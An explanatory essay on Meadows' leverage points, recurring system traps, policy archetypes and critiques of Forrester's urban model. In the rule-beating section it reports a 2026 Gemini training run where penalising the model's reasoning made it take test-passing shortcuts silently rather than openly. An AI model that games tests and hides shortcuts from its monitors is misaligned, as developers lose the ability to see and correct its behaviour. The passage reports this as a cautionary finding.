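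Meadows introduces this story in the 1997 article with "the story goes", and it is hard to know how reliable it is. Differences in household size or habits could explain some of the gap. The article also has a better case. In 1986 the US government required factories to report their hazardous air pollution publicly. The law set no limits or fines, yet by 1990 emissions had fallen by 40%, and one chemical company cut its emissions by 90% to get off a list of the top ten polluters. This before-and-after comparison relies on what factories reported and includes no similar factories outside the law, so other causes may have contributed. It is also hard to say whether the government changed an information flow or a rule, since the law required factories to publish the information.

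Information has to reach the right people in a compelling form. If everyone who pumps from an aquifer learns that the water is falling, they may race to take what is left. Meadows would prefer a water price that rises steeply once pumping exceeds the rate at which the aquifer refills. Koskimäki gives the example of Earth Overshoot Day, the date by which humanity has used more than the planet can renew that year. Campaigners announce it annually, but this has had no visible effect and the date keeps getting earlier, because the feedback loops that could respond are too weak.

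Meadows says that price is a misleading signal in fisheries, because scarce fish become more expensive and the last few become more profitable to catch. But in her fishery model, the rising cost of catching scarce fish was enough to restrain an inefficient fleet. Whether price helps or harms depends on whether the price of a fish rises faster than the cost of catching it.

Meadows thinks many feedback loops are missing because people avoid accountability for their own decisions. She suggests deliberately uncomfortable remedies, such as making a town take its drinking water from just downstream of its own sewage pipe, or making an official who approves a nuclear power station keep the waste on the lawn. She notes that such ideas tend to be popular with ordinary people but not with those in power.

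### Rules

Rules determine what people may do, what they must do and what happens if they don't. Changing one rule can affect thousands of decisions, because everyone in the system takes it into account. Meadows asked her students to imagine a college where they graded the teachers, or where professors earned tenure by solving real-world problems instead of publishing papers. The professors would have the same offices and colleagues but would presumably spend their time quite differently. This thought experiment illustrates how rules change behaviour, but it can't show how large the change would be, or how soon professors would learn to game the new rule by choosing problems that looked harder than they were.

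Meadows puts even more weight on who controls the rules. She notes that lobbyists gather when Congress writes laws, and she considers the Supreme Court more powerful than Congress because it interprets the Constitution, which contains the rules for making rules. Control of the rules also alarmed her about the World Trade Organization. In her view, corporations had designed its rules for their own benefit, closed most of its meetings to the press and left countries to compete by weakening their environmental and social safeguards. She offers little support for this view, but the example shows how a rule can control the flow of information. If meetings are closed, nobody outside can respond to what happens in them.

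Her historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who opened up information in the Soviet Union and changed its economic rules. She says "tremendous change" followed. Because he did both together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The country also broke up in 1991, which he had not intended, so a leverage point can make a change larger without making it go the way the reformer hoped.

### Self-organisation

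Self-organisation is a system's ability to change its own structure, for example by adding a new loop, rule or department. Meadows breaks it into three parts: a varied stock of material, a source of new variation and a test that determines what survives. In evolution these are DNA, mutation and a changing environment. In technology they are accumulated knowledge, human creativity and whatever the market will reward or governments and foundations will fund. Someone who wants an institution to adapt can work on any of the three parts.

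Suppose a health region has forty clinics. If each clinic may design its own booking system and can see which systems cut waiting times, the best ideas can spread and combine. After a few years the region may have a system that nobody at headquarters would have thought of. If headquarters instead imposes one system on all forty, it may save money straight away, but it will have fewer alternatives to draw on when conditions change. Meadows says people resist encouraging variety because it means losing control.

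She points to hundreds of computer models in which complex patterns evolve from simple rules. These models show that simple rules can be enough to generate variety, but not that a particular agency would gain from more of it. Variety also has drawbacks that she mostly doesn't discuss. Many of the forty booking systems would be worse than the standard one, and patients would have to use them while the clinics found out which ones were worse.

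### Goals, and how to tell what they are

The clinics need some test of which booking systems to keep. Clinics that aim to cut costs will end up with different systems from clinics that aim to cut waits, even if both are equally free to experiment. This is why Meadows ranks goals above self-organisation. She distinguishes the goals of single loops, such as a thermostat setting, from the goal of a whole system, which people inside it often fail to recognise. She thinks the real goal of most companies is to grow and bring customers, suppliers and regulators under their control. Most would say their goal is profit, but she considers profit only a condition for staying in business.

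Meadows ranks replacing people at the bottom of the list, but she makes an exception for a leader who can change the system's goal. Her example is Ronald Reagan, who repeatedly said that the aim was to get government off people's backs. In the 1997 article she wrote that he had changed behaviour in the United States and even the world. In the book she claims only that he changed "public discourse", a much less impressive claim but one that is easier to defend. She also grants that larger changes, including corporations' growing power over government, let him succeed. A leader who announces a goal that many people already share may get credit for a change that would have happened anyway.

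To change a system's goal, people first have to know what it is, and Meadows advises them to infer it from the system's behaviour and ignore stated aims. If a government says it cares about the environment but spends little money or effort on protecting it, environmental protection is not its purpose. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, expressed a similar idea in the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends assuming from the start that a system's results are exactly those its design calls for. Meadows is more careful about intention, saying that a system's purpose need not be anybody's purpose and that nobody intends to produce a society full of addiction and crime.

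Scott Alexander attacked the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in April 2025. He wrote that a cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as possible, and curing cancer is hard. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, he added, and that is obviously not their purpose. Assistant Village Idiot's *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025) quotes his other complaint, that nobody applies the phrase to airlines, where it is plainly true, and that people use it to argue, for instance, that police who solve few crimes must exist to tolerate crime.

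According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, the most popular defence of the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" was a more modest claim. If a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering, but objected that the slogan treats it as the only possible explanation. A reader answered that systems always have several purposes, which often conflict. Another suggestion was that a system's purpose includes any side effects that people foresaw and accepted. Someone replied that this is neither how people use the phrase nor a fair use of the word "purpose".

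Meadows' own illustration offers a better test of purpose than the slogan. A frog catches one fly by turning right, another by turning left and a third by turning round. Its movements vary but the result stays the same, so its purpose has to do with catching flies. By this test, emitting carbon dioxide is not a purpose of New York's buses. If the city switched to electric buses, managers would not try to restore the emissions, but if a street closed, they would reroute the buses to keep carrying passengers. The test can also expose a hidden goal. If a ministry responds to every budget cut by dropping inspections and protecting its headquarters, protecting the headquarters is probably one of its goals.

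The dispute matters for the ranking because, if people infer goals only from results, they will say a leader has changed the goal when results follow, but not when the leader announces a new goal and changes nothing. No failure could then count against the claim that changing goals is powerful. To test that claim, researchers would have to establish the goal from separate evidence, such as whom the organisation promotes or what it gives up under pressure, before looking at the results.

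### Paradigms

A paradigm is the set of shared assumptions from which goals and rules arise. Meadows illustrates it with Forrester's saying that every society has an idea of how the tax burden should fairly be shared, and that exemptions, complications and cheating will push actual payments towards that idea whatever the law is. If he is right, a government that rewrites the tax code without changing the idea of fairness will achieve less than it expects. This is hard to reconcile with her remarks on rules, where she calls informal social agreements weaker than laws.

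Meadows takes her advice on changing a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. She recommends repeatedly pointing out the failures of the old view, speaking confidently from the new one, putting people who share it in positions of visibility and power, and working with the open-minded middle instead of arguing with reactionaries. She adds that building a model can help, because it forces people to look at the system from outside. Putting supporters of the new view in power means replacing people, which she elsewhere considers a weak way to change a system.

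The top item on the list is transcending paradigms, which means recognising that no paradigm is "true" and choosing whichever serves the purpose. Meadows compares it to Buddhist enlightenment and gives no institutional example. A modest example might be a health ministry that can think of hospitals as competing businesses for one problem and as a public service for another, without insisting that either view is the correct one. The obesity study left this item out as an unlikely place for local government to intervene.

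### The argument for the order

The case for the upper half of the list is that higher items determine lower ones. A paradigm gives rise to goals, goals shape everything below them, and a self-organising system can change its own rules, loops and physical structure. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* similarly describes the four groups as a nested hierarchy in which intent shapes design, design determines feedback, and feedback determines which parameters people can or should adjust.

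But lower leverage points also influence higher ones. Koskimäki argues that a system's goals emerge from its incentives and can conflict with what the people in it want. Incentives are rules, so on this view rules produce goals. Meadows herself says that land, factories and people change slowly and limit how fast any leader can change a nation's direction. Early in the book she ranks a system's purpose above its connections and its connections above its parts, but she says that to ask which matters most is "to ask an unsystemic question".

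In the lower half of the list, Meadows relies on a different argument, that some things are hard to change. She ranks buffers, physical structure and delays low for this reason, though she thinks each can have large effects. But she doesn't apply the argument to paradigms. She considers the objection that they belong at the bottom because nothing is harder to change, and answers that one person can change a paradigm in a millisecond, at no expense. She then concedes that whole societies resist such a change more than anything else. This concession matters more than her answer, because the list is meant for changing societies and institutions.

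It is unclear whether Meadows ranks leverage points by their effect or by their effect for a given amount of effort. Linnér and Wibeck (2021), in *Drivers of sustainability transformations*, define a leverage point as a part of the system that people can influence "for a proportionally greater effect", which seems to require some account of effort. Meadows says the higher the leverage point, the more the system will resist changing it. If resistance rises as fast as effect, an hour of work achieves about as much at the bottom of the list as at the top. Koskimäki takes the first reading, in which rank reflects power over the system and doesn't indicate where to start.

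Meadows called the list a work in progress and "not a recipe for finding leverage points", and said that its order was "slithery" and that every item had exceptions. Many later writers have treated the list as firmer than she did.

### Depth, combinations and the missing theory

Calling the upper items deep and the lower ones shallow can hide another circular argument. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* describes changes to shallow points as relatively ineffective, and says that even minor changes to deep ones can alter the behaviour of the whole system. If that is the definition, deep interventions work better by definition, and no observation could show otherwise. The article also gives a definition that researchers could test, based on which part of the system people change. The share of land under protection is a parameter, for example, while a right of species to persist is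 part of the design. The article adds that shallow measures such as protecting more land remain crucial.

Real policies are difficult to sort into Meadows's categories. She lists taxes under numbers, pollution taxes under balancing loops and progressive income tax under reinforcing loops. She puts the Freedom of Information Act under balancing loops, although it is plainly about information. These choices are defensible, since taxes can have different effects, but an analyst has to know which loop a tax affects before placing it. An analyst who already knows that a tax weakened a powerful loop may be tempted to place it higher on the list.

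Koskimäki finds that writers also confuse leverage points with interventions and outcomes. A widely used 2020 list by Chan and colleagues includes "total consumption and waste", which is an outcome people want to change, not a place to intervene. Koskimäki condenses Meadows' twelve points into five: societal goals; structural goals; key parameters; information flows and feedback loops; and other flows and parameters. This ranks some parameters above information flows. But the scheme calls a parameter "key" if it influences underlying structures, and counts only changes large enough to transform the system, so it again has the problem of defining a leverage point by its effects.

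Leverage points also affect one another. Koskimäki, following Fischer and Riechers, notes that some weaker measures work only after a deeper change, while others help bring one about. Publishing hospital waiting times might do nothing until managers have the authority to act on them, but it might also create the public anger that gets managers that authority. Ranking each measure separately leaves out these effects. *Earth stewardship* therefore looks at how changes in policy and in social norms interact. Linnér and Wibeck warn that the image of a lever suggests a simple system in which one change brings the desired result.

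Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, argues that nobody has properly tested or criticised the ranking in the decades since Meadows published it, and calls for a theory of leverage. Murphy asks whether the list is complete and in the right order. As starting points, Murphy suggests that leverage is relative, because a policymaker can change a rule far more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better with a weaker point within reach. Leverage is also fractal, meaning that leverage points have leverage points of their own, so the activist might look for whatever would most easily move the policymaker. Bottlenecks, through which change has to pass, may matter just as much.

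Such a theory would also need a reliable way to find leverage points. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* (2025) reports that there is still no standard method for finding them from qualitative evidence, so two teams studying the same institution could produce different lists.

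## Recurring traps in organisations and policy

People without a model of an institution or a standard method for finding its leverage points can still check whether it resembles a structure that modellers already understand. System dynamics researchers call these recurring structures archetypes. Meadows describes eight that cause persistent trouble, which she calls system traps, and offers a way out of each. In her view, pushing harder on the same policy usually fails because it leaves the feedback loops unchanged.

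### Actors who pull against each other

Policy resistance occurs when several actors try to move one stock towards different goals. Each of them runs a balancing loop, so when one gains ground the others push back harder. Meadows gives the example of a city's drug supply. Suppose the police want a supply of 0, addicts and their suppliers want 100, and each side's effort is proportional to its distance from its goal. If both sides respond equally strongly, the supply settles at 50. If the police respond twice as strongly, it drops to 33. If the addicts and suppliers then do the same, the supply returns to 50, with both sides working twice as hard as at the start.

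Meadows's institutional example is Romania, whose government banned abortion for women under 45 in the 1960s to increase the population. Births jumped, then fell nearly to their old level as women turned to illegal abortions. Maternal deaths tripled, and families left many unwanted children in orphanages.

Meadows recommends that people stop pushing and look for a goal that everyone shares. She argues that stopping does less harm than people fear, because much of the opposing effort was a response to their own. In the drug example, that holds only if both sides ease off together. If the police alone stopped, the supply would rise to 100.

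Her best example of a shared goal is Sweden, which also worried about low birth rates in the 1930s. Its government found that it agreed with families on the care of children, though not on how many to have. It paid for obstetric care, schools and help for poor families, as well as contraception and abortion, on the principle that every child should be wanted. The Swedish birth rate has gone up and down several times since, without causing alarm. The policy ended the conflict, but the case doesn't show that it led to more births, which was the original aim.

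Escalation also involves rivals, but each sets its goal by looking at the other. One of Meadows' examples is hospitals competing to have the most advanced scanners, and AI developers may be in a similar race. Suppose two hospitals each spend 100 a year on equipment and take turns raising their budgets to 10% above the other's. After ten increases between them, the larger budget is 259. Each hospital's effort to close its own gap is a balancing loop, but together the two loops form a reinforcing loop.

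One way out is for one side to step back. If one hospital became content with 90% of its rival's budget while the rival still insisted on being 5% ahead, both budgets would shrink by 5.5% a round, because 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945. This works only if the rival sets its budget by comparison. A hospital that wants every scanner it can afford would keep buying. Meadows adds that whoever steps back has to survive the rival's temporary advantage. Alternatively, the two sides can negotiate limits, which add balancing loops that restrain them both.

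### Shared pastures and repeat winners

In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share because each gets the whole benefit of using it but bears only part of the harm. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner a gain of 1 but causes the group a loss of 3 in grass. The owner bears only a tenth of that loss, or 0.3, and ends up 0.7 better off, while the group as a whole ends up 2 worse off.

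Each herd grows through a reinforcing loop, since income from the cows is used to buy more cows. Thinning grass should lead owners to buy fewer, but this balancing loop is missing or too slow. Once the grass is thin enough, another reinforcing loop begins. The cows eat the base of the stems, rain washes the soil away, and still less grass grows.

Household rubbish collection has the same structure when a town pays for it out of general taxes. Meadows notes that many towns now charge households by the amount they throw away, which restores the missing feedback loop. She recommends persuading users to use less of a shared resource, dividing it among private owners, or regulating access to it. A herder who owned the pasture would bear the full cost of 3 and wouldn't buy the cow. But some resources, such as the atmosphere, can't be divided, so regulation is often the only dependable option.

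Shared pastures are not always overgrazed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described Swiss villages and Spanish irrigation communities whose members had made and enforced their own rules for centuries. These cases fit Meadows' remedy of regulation. They also show that an analyst can't predict what will happen just from knowing that a resource is shared and limited.

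"Success to the successful" is a reinforcing loop in which winning one round provides the means to win the next. Meadows' neighbourhood once offered $100 for the best display of Christmas lights. The winning family spent the money on more lights and won three years in a row, after which the neighbours suspended the contest.

Her institutional example is market competition. A firm with a slight advantage earns more, invests more and widens its lead until few competitors remain. This can take a long time. If two firms start equal and one grows by 7% a year while the other grows by 5%, the faster one has 72% of their combined size after 50 years. The loop also does not always run to its end. Meadows points out that the many American car companies were reduced to three, but by the early 1990s Japanese firms were selling a large share of the cars bought in America.

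Antitrust law and inheritance tax can counter this trap, and losers can move into another market. Meadows also suggests prizes that don't help the winner in the next round, which would have saved the Christmas contest. She warns that large companies can use their winnings to weaken the enforcement of antitrust law.

### Slipping standards and outside help

Drift to low performance begins with an ordinary balancing loop, in which people try to improve when their performance falls below a standard. It becomes a trap when they also lower the standard to match an overly pessimistic view of how they are performing.

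Suppose a hospital sets a standard of 100 on some measure of service and meets it. Its managers remember the complaints better than the thanks, so they believe the score is 95, which is 5% too low. They decide that 95 is about all anyone can expect, and the staff work to that. In the next round the true score is 95, the managers perceive 90.25, and the standard falls again. After ten rounds the standard is 100 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 60. This is a reinforcing loop, since a lower standard leads to less effort and lower performance, which lowers the standard again.

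If the standard is fixed at 100, the managers' pessimism helps a little, because they push until the score looks like 100, when it is really about 105. A partly fixed standard also stops the decline. If the managers set each new standard halfway between the original 100 and the score they perceive, the score stops falling at about 95. Even if the original counts for only a tenth, it stops at about 69.

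Meadows recommends absolute standards or, better still, standards based on the best past performance, so that better performance raises the standard and encourages further improvement. But these standards can rise too far. If managers overestimated performance by 5% and reset the standard to match each time, after ten rounds they would be asking for 63% more than the original standard. A fixed standard, such as England's 18-week limit on waits for hospital treatment, shows how far performance falls short but doesn't give anyone the means to improve it.

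In shifting the burden to the intervenor, which Meadows also calls addiction, a quick fix weakens a system's own ability to cope. Her examples include a badly run company that lives on government subsidies. A hospital could come to depend on agency nurses in the same way. If it is short of staff, it ought to train more nurses and keep the ones it has, but an agency can fill the gaps within days. Hiring agency nurses is a balancing loop that relieves the shortage. But if the agency's bills use up the training budget, and permanent nurses resign because temporary ones earn more, the hospital needs more agency staff. Firms that skip maintenance and training to meet this month's output target are in a similar position, which researchers call the capability trap.

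The way out of burden-shifting is to ask why the system's own correction is failing, strengthen that correction, and then withdraw the help, gradually if possible. Meadows accepts that some systems need outside help. She lists smallpox vaccination as an example of burden-shifting because populations once built up partial immunity by themselves, but she agrees that full protection is better. An analyst therefore has to show both that people depend on the help and that it is eroding an ability worth recovering.

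### Beating the rule and obeying the wrong one

Rule beating means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. In the 1970s Vermont began to require a complicated approval for developments that created lots of ten acres or less. According to Meadows, the state now has an extraordinary number of lots just over ten acres.

A regulator and the people it regulates each run a balancing loop. The regulator corrects what it can observe, and the people try to limit the burden of complying. Often the easiest way to meet both goals is to change only what the regulator observes. If the regulator then tightens the rule, evasion becomes more valuable, and the distortion can grow. Meadows therefore advises treating evasion as a sign that the rule is badly designed, and redesigning it so that people use their ingenuity to achieve its purpose.

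A recent example comes from AI training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to catch shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

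The run was small and did not feed into any released model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 11 unmentioned shortcuts at the start there were about 46 at the end. Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from the penalty's input. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

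The comparison with Meadows' trap is an interpretation that Google does not make itself. The comparison fits because the model's reasoning came to look more compliant while its behaviour did not improve. The penalty also damaged the information that Google would have needed to notice this. Dragan and Popa cite the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Meadows would similarly advise changing the rule instead of enforcing it harder.

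Seeking the wrong goal is almost the opposite of rule beating. A single balancing loop works properly, but its target doesn't measure what people want. India's early family planning programmes set targets for the number of contraceptive coils implanted, and doctors eager to meet them implanted coils without the patients' approval. Meadows recommends choosing indicators that reflect real welfare and, above all, not mistaking effort for results. Spending per pupil measures effort, and a school system told to maximise it will spend money whether or not anyone learns more.

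Meadows tells the two traps apart by asking whether something stupid is happening because it is the rule or because it is the way around the rule. Both are true of Google's model. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, so taking them silently was a way around the rule. But training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, and in this run silence scored well, so the model was also doing what the rule rewarded. Meadows allows that one rule can produce both traps. The remedy is the same for both in this case, but not always. More careful checking might stop a cheat, but it makes an obedient worker pursue the wrong target even harder.

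### Senge's list and Wolstenholme's four forms

Many managers first learned about archetypes from *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) by Peter Senge, a management researcher at MIT. His list shares escalation, success to the successful, the tragedy of the commons, eroding goals and shifting the burden with Meadows' list, but omits rule beating and seeking the wrong goal. He also includes limits to growth and a variant of it, growth and underinvestment. In that variant, a growing company strains its capacity, service gets worse and customers leave, and the company then takes the weaker demand as a reason not to expand.

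The two lists also use one name for different structures. Meadows gives "fixes that fail" as another name for policy resistance, where several actors pull against one another. Senge's version needs only one actor, whose quick fix relieves a symptom but later makes the problem worse through a delayed side effect. A company that borrows to pay the interest on its debts is in Senge's trap without anyone resisting it, so Meadows' advice to find a shared goal would not help.

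Eric Wolstenholme, a British system dynamics researcher, proposed in 2003 that the whole collection reduces to four forms. Each has one loop that produces the intended result of an action and another that produces an unintended one. The unintended loop often runs through a different department or organisation, where the people who acted can't see it. The table lists his four forms alongside Senge's archetypes. Wolstenholme wrote before Meadows' book came out, so the last column is an interpretation of her traps in his terms.

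| Wolstenholme's form | Intended loop | Unintended loop | Senge's archetypes | Meadows' traps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underachievement | Reinforcing | Balancing | Limits to growth, growth and underinvestment, tragedy of the commons | Tragedy of the commons |
| Out of control | Balancing | Reinforcing | Fixes that fail, shifting the burden | Shifting the burden |
| Relative achievement | Reinforcing | Reinforcing | Success to the successful | Success to the successful |
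| Relative control | Balancing | Balancing | Escalation, eroding goals | Escalation, drift to low performance, policy resistance |

The scheme is tidy and gives analysts the useful habit of looking for the unintended loop on the other side of an organisational boundary. But Wolstenholme's four forms are all the possible pairings of two kinds of loop, so any story with an intended loop and an unintended one must fit one of them. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the story is true.

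### Advice to governments on clean energy

Archetypes are still used in policy advice. In 2025 British researchers published *System Archetypes of the Energy Transition*, a brief for governments. Rosenow (2026), in *How ‘feedback loops’ and ‘non-linear thinking’ can inform climate policy*, explains that the brief aims to help policymakers recognise patterns that standard economic analysis can miss. In 2026 Collett, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues published a shorter version, *Virtuous and vicious cycles in the energy transition*, which describes six archetypes and matches each with advice.

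Two of the six involve solar power. Building more panels makes them cheaper, which leads people to build still more, and by 2020 the world had over ten times the solar capacity that forecasters had expected in 2006. The advice here is to subsidise promising technologies while they are still expensive. But solar farms all produce electricity during the same sunny hours, which pushes down the price they receive for it. This balancing loop can stop investment before a country has as much solar power as it needs. Collett and colleagues suggest contracts that protect producers from swings in the market price.

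Another of their archetypes closely resembles "success to the successful". For example, battery and hydrogen cars competed for investment until about 2008, when batteries took a clear lead and investment shifted to them. The remaining three archetypes cover pairs of technologies that help each other, such as solar power and storage; carbon markets, where one firm's emissions cut lowers the permit price and makes it cheaper for others to pollute; and the utility death spiral.

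In the death spiral, some customers leave a gas or electricity network, so the rest pay more towards its fixed costs and more of them leave. Collett and colleagues see a risk of this in Britain's gas network and Pakistan's electricity grid, and advise regulators to plan for closures and to help vulnerable customers disconnect. Whether the loop becomes a spiral depends on how many customers leave when bills rise, which the diagram doesn't show. Suppose 10% of customers leave and the others' bills go up by 11%. If each 1% rise in bills makes 0.5% of the remaining customers leave, the departures die out after about 19% have gone. If each 1% rise makes 1% or more leave, eventually nobody is left. The loop is the same in both cases, but regulators would need to offer only modest help with bills in the first, whereas in the second they would need a plan to close the network.

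The solar archetype is more informative because its proponents say where it doesn't apply. Rosenow notes that nuclear and hydroelectric power have not had the same rapid falls in cost, and attributes this to their size, their complexity and the need to design each plant for its site. If that is right, new technologies that come in small, identical units should also get cheap quickly, while large custom-built ones should not. Someone could test this by listing technologies of both kinds today and checking their costs in ten years. The brief's aims and examples don't yet show that governments make better decisions after reading it.

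### Can an archetype fit any story?

A football club sacks its coach after a bad run, then sacks the next one too. This might be a fix that fails, if each sacking unsettles the players. It might be shifting the burden, if the club keeps hiring coaches instead of developing young players as it should. It might even be drift to low performance, if the owners expect a little less of each new coach. All three explanations sound sensible, and someone who already knows the result can choose any of them.

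McLean, Read and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, applied archetypes to football coaching more systematically. A coach and two researchers picked four recurring problems, including the high turnover of coaches, and drew a causal loop diagram of each. They then matched the four diagrams to four archetypes, and four more experts reviewed and refined the matches. The paper concludes that the archetypes fit well. Drawing the diagrams before choosing the archetypes was a sensible precaution. But the reviewers saw the matches before judging them, so their agreement isn't independent. The researchers also studied only known problems and didn't look for clubs that had the same loops and were doing fine.

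Causal loop diagrams have a more technical weakness, which Richardson set out in *Problems with Causal-Loop Diagrams* (1986). They don't distinguish stocks from flows, and a common definition of a plus sign as meaning that both variables move in the same direction is wrong when the arrow runs from a flow to a stock. If a town has 130 births and 100 deaths a year and births fall to 120, its population still grows, by 20 a year instead of 30. The Systems Thinker, which had adopted the labels "s" for same and "o" for opposite, later published advice to return to plus and minus for this reason, since those signs can mean higher or lower than the variable would otherwise have been.

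Collett and colleagues still make this mistake, defining a positive arrow as one whose variables move in the same direction. Suppose a country builds fewer solar farms this year than last. The total number of solar farms still grows, and so does the pressure on electricity prices, but anyone who took the definition literally might expect the pressure to fall.

A reader also cannot safely infer a system's behaviour from a loop's label. The car dealer's ordering rule was a balancing loop, yet it could produce growing swings in inventory.

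In *Reinterpreting 'generic structure'* (1996), Lane and Smart criticised the idea of a structure that transfers from one system to another. They argued that system dynamics researchers were using the term "generic structure" for three things that rested on quite different assumptions, so it was no longer useful as a single concept. The first is a full simulation of a type of situation, such as a model of urban growth that an analyst can adjust to fit a particular city. The second is a small set of equations that modellers reuse as a component, like the dealer's rule for correcting her stock. The third is the archetype, a loop diagram with a lesson attached.

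The difference matters when somebody asks why a structure that explained one organisation should explain another. Lane later concluded that people can gain confidence in the two kinds with equations in the ordinary scientific way, whereas archetypes offer only metaphorical thinking. The dealer's equations support this, since they predict how much the cycle will shorten if deliveries are faster, and a manager could find that the prediction is wrong. The escalation diagram alone gives no such number, and getting one required invented budgets and an invented 10%.

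Defenders reply that an archetype is meant to be a hypothesis, a quick first guess at which loops matter, which analysts should then quantify and simulate. McLean and colleagues likewise describe loop diagrams as useful for capturing hypotheses. This defence is fair, but it applies only when analysts do the quantifying and simulation. The football study stopped at the diagrams, as many workshops and consultants' reports do, yet it named leverage points as if its hypothesis had been confirmed.

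Researchers could test some archetypes, such as drift to low performance, without a full simulation. Some hospitals set each year's internal targets from last year's results, while others have to use a target fixed externally. A researcher could sort them into two groups from board papers, without seeing how they performed afterwards, and predict that the first group will decline relative to the second. A shortage of money or a bad winter should affect both groups, so neither would easily explain a growing gap between them. If no gap appeared, drift would be a poor explanation for those hospitals, even if it seemed to describe individual ones well.

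## Models of cities and the world, and methods for computing leverage

In *Leverage Points*, the longer version of her article, Meadows introduces her ranked list with two results from simulations by Jay Forrester. In one, economic growth worsened the problems that governments hoped it would solve. In the other, subsidised housing made a city poorer. Meadows took both as cases of people finding the right leverage point and pushing it in the wrong direction. Critics have been changing the assumptions of such models ever since to see whether the results still hold.

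### Forrester's city

Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969) simulates an imaginary city on a fixed area of land. Its people are managers, workers or "underemployed", meaning poor people with unskilled work or none. While land is plentiful, businesses attract people and people attract more businesses. Once the land fills up, the buildings age. Older firms employ fewer people and older homes pass to poorer tenants, so after about 250 simulated years the city stabilises with too few jobs and plenty of cheap housing. A master's thesis, *Simulating the role of land constraints in Forrester's Urban dynamics model* (2001), identifies the loss of empty land as the decisive factor in this decline.

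Forrester then tried four programmes on the stagnant city. Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* lists them as jobs for the underemployed, training, subsidies for welfare and education, and low-cost housing. All four made conditions worse after some early improvement. In a speech quoted in Rebuilding Place in the Urban Space (2016), Forrester recalled that the book was his first modelling work to produce "strong emotional reactions", and that low-cost housing came out as the most damaging policy.

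The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer from the Computer* (1971) explains how the housing programme causes harm. The programme, paid for by a higher level of government, aims to build homes for 5% of the underemployed each year, but shortages of land and labour keep the average to 2.5%. Even at that rate, the new homes take land that new businesses would have used and draw large numbers of underemployed people into the city, so more people compete for fewer jobs.

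The model's results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that businesses build wherever there is land, so each new block of flats reduces the number of jobs in the city. The second is that people keep arriving as long as the city is more attractive than everywhere else, so better housing brings in newcomers until something else, such as the chance of finding work, has become bad enough to stop them. This balancing loop would undermine almost any attempt to improve only one condition for the poor. Forrester's remedy was to demolish slum housing and give the land to new businesses.

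### Changing the city's assumptions

The sociologist Martin Jaeckel argued that readers should judge a model's predictions by the assumptions that determine them. In *Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (1972), he therefore varied the parameters and structure of Forrester's model to find out which ones controlled the outcome. Jarzynka (2006) did the same, with a focus on housing policy, in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*.

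Jarzynka noticed that the model had no category for condemned homes. It counted them as cheap housing that poor people could live in, so the city already had spare homes when the building programme began, and predictably, adding more didn't help. When she moved unlivable homes into a separate stock, the model showed a housing shortage, as many real cities have. Slum clearance then lost most of its benefit. Removing 5% of slum housing a year had reduced unemployment among the poor in Forrester's version, but removing 5% of the unlivable homes changed very little in hers.

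Forrester also assumed that a subsidised building programme could make underemployed people up to three times as likely to move in, in addition to the effect of having more homes available. Jarzynka objected that Washington was paying for such programmes in most cities, so no city would stand out. When she removed the extra attraction from the model, the results hardly changed. Building homes still raised unemployment among the poor, whichever class the homes were for. Rent vouchers, which add no buildings, did not raise it, but they had little effect at the rate she tested. Her test doesn't fully address her objection, because extra homes still make the modelled city more attractive than an outside world that is building none.

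She also kept the assumption that firms fill empty land, which fits Detroit poorly. Detroit had zoned land for business, trained a skilled workforce and built little public housing, yet firms had moved to places with cheaper labour, and by the 1990s the city had 60,000 empty lots. Jarzynka got a city like Detroit out of the model by making workers and managers much more reluctant to live among poor people, and she counted this in the model's favour. But she had no data on how strong that reluctance is. If that unmeasured number decides whether the land fills up or lies empty, a mayor can't use the model to predict which will happen.

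The conclusion about subsidised housing also depends on how success is defined. Forrester judged the city by its land use and its mix of people over decades. A family that leaves a worse home elsewhere for a subsidised one may be better off even if the city's unemployment rate rises, and the model does not include the place they left.

### Real housing since 1969

Meadows thought events had vindicated Forrester, because city after city was tearing down its big housing projects. But under HOPE VI, the main American demolition programme, housing authorities were replacing much of what they demolished with another kind of subsidised housing, which mixed poor tenants with better-off ones. Jarzynka reports that by mid-2003 they had demolished 76,393 homes or marked them for demolition, and had built or renovated 44,871 to replace them.

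In *Moved to Opportunity* (2018), Eric Chyn followed children who had to move when Chicago demolished their public housing. As adults, they were 9% more likely to have a job and earned 16% more than children from similar buildings that were not demolished. Their families had received rent vouchers, so the study is evidence against concentrated public housing but not against subsidies. In *Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard?* (2019), Rebecca Diamond and Tim McQuade found that subsidised buildings raised nearby house prices by 6.5% and reduced crime in poor neighbourhoods, but lowered prices by 2.5% in richer ones.

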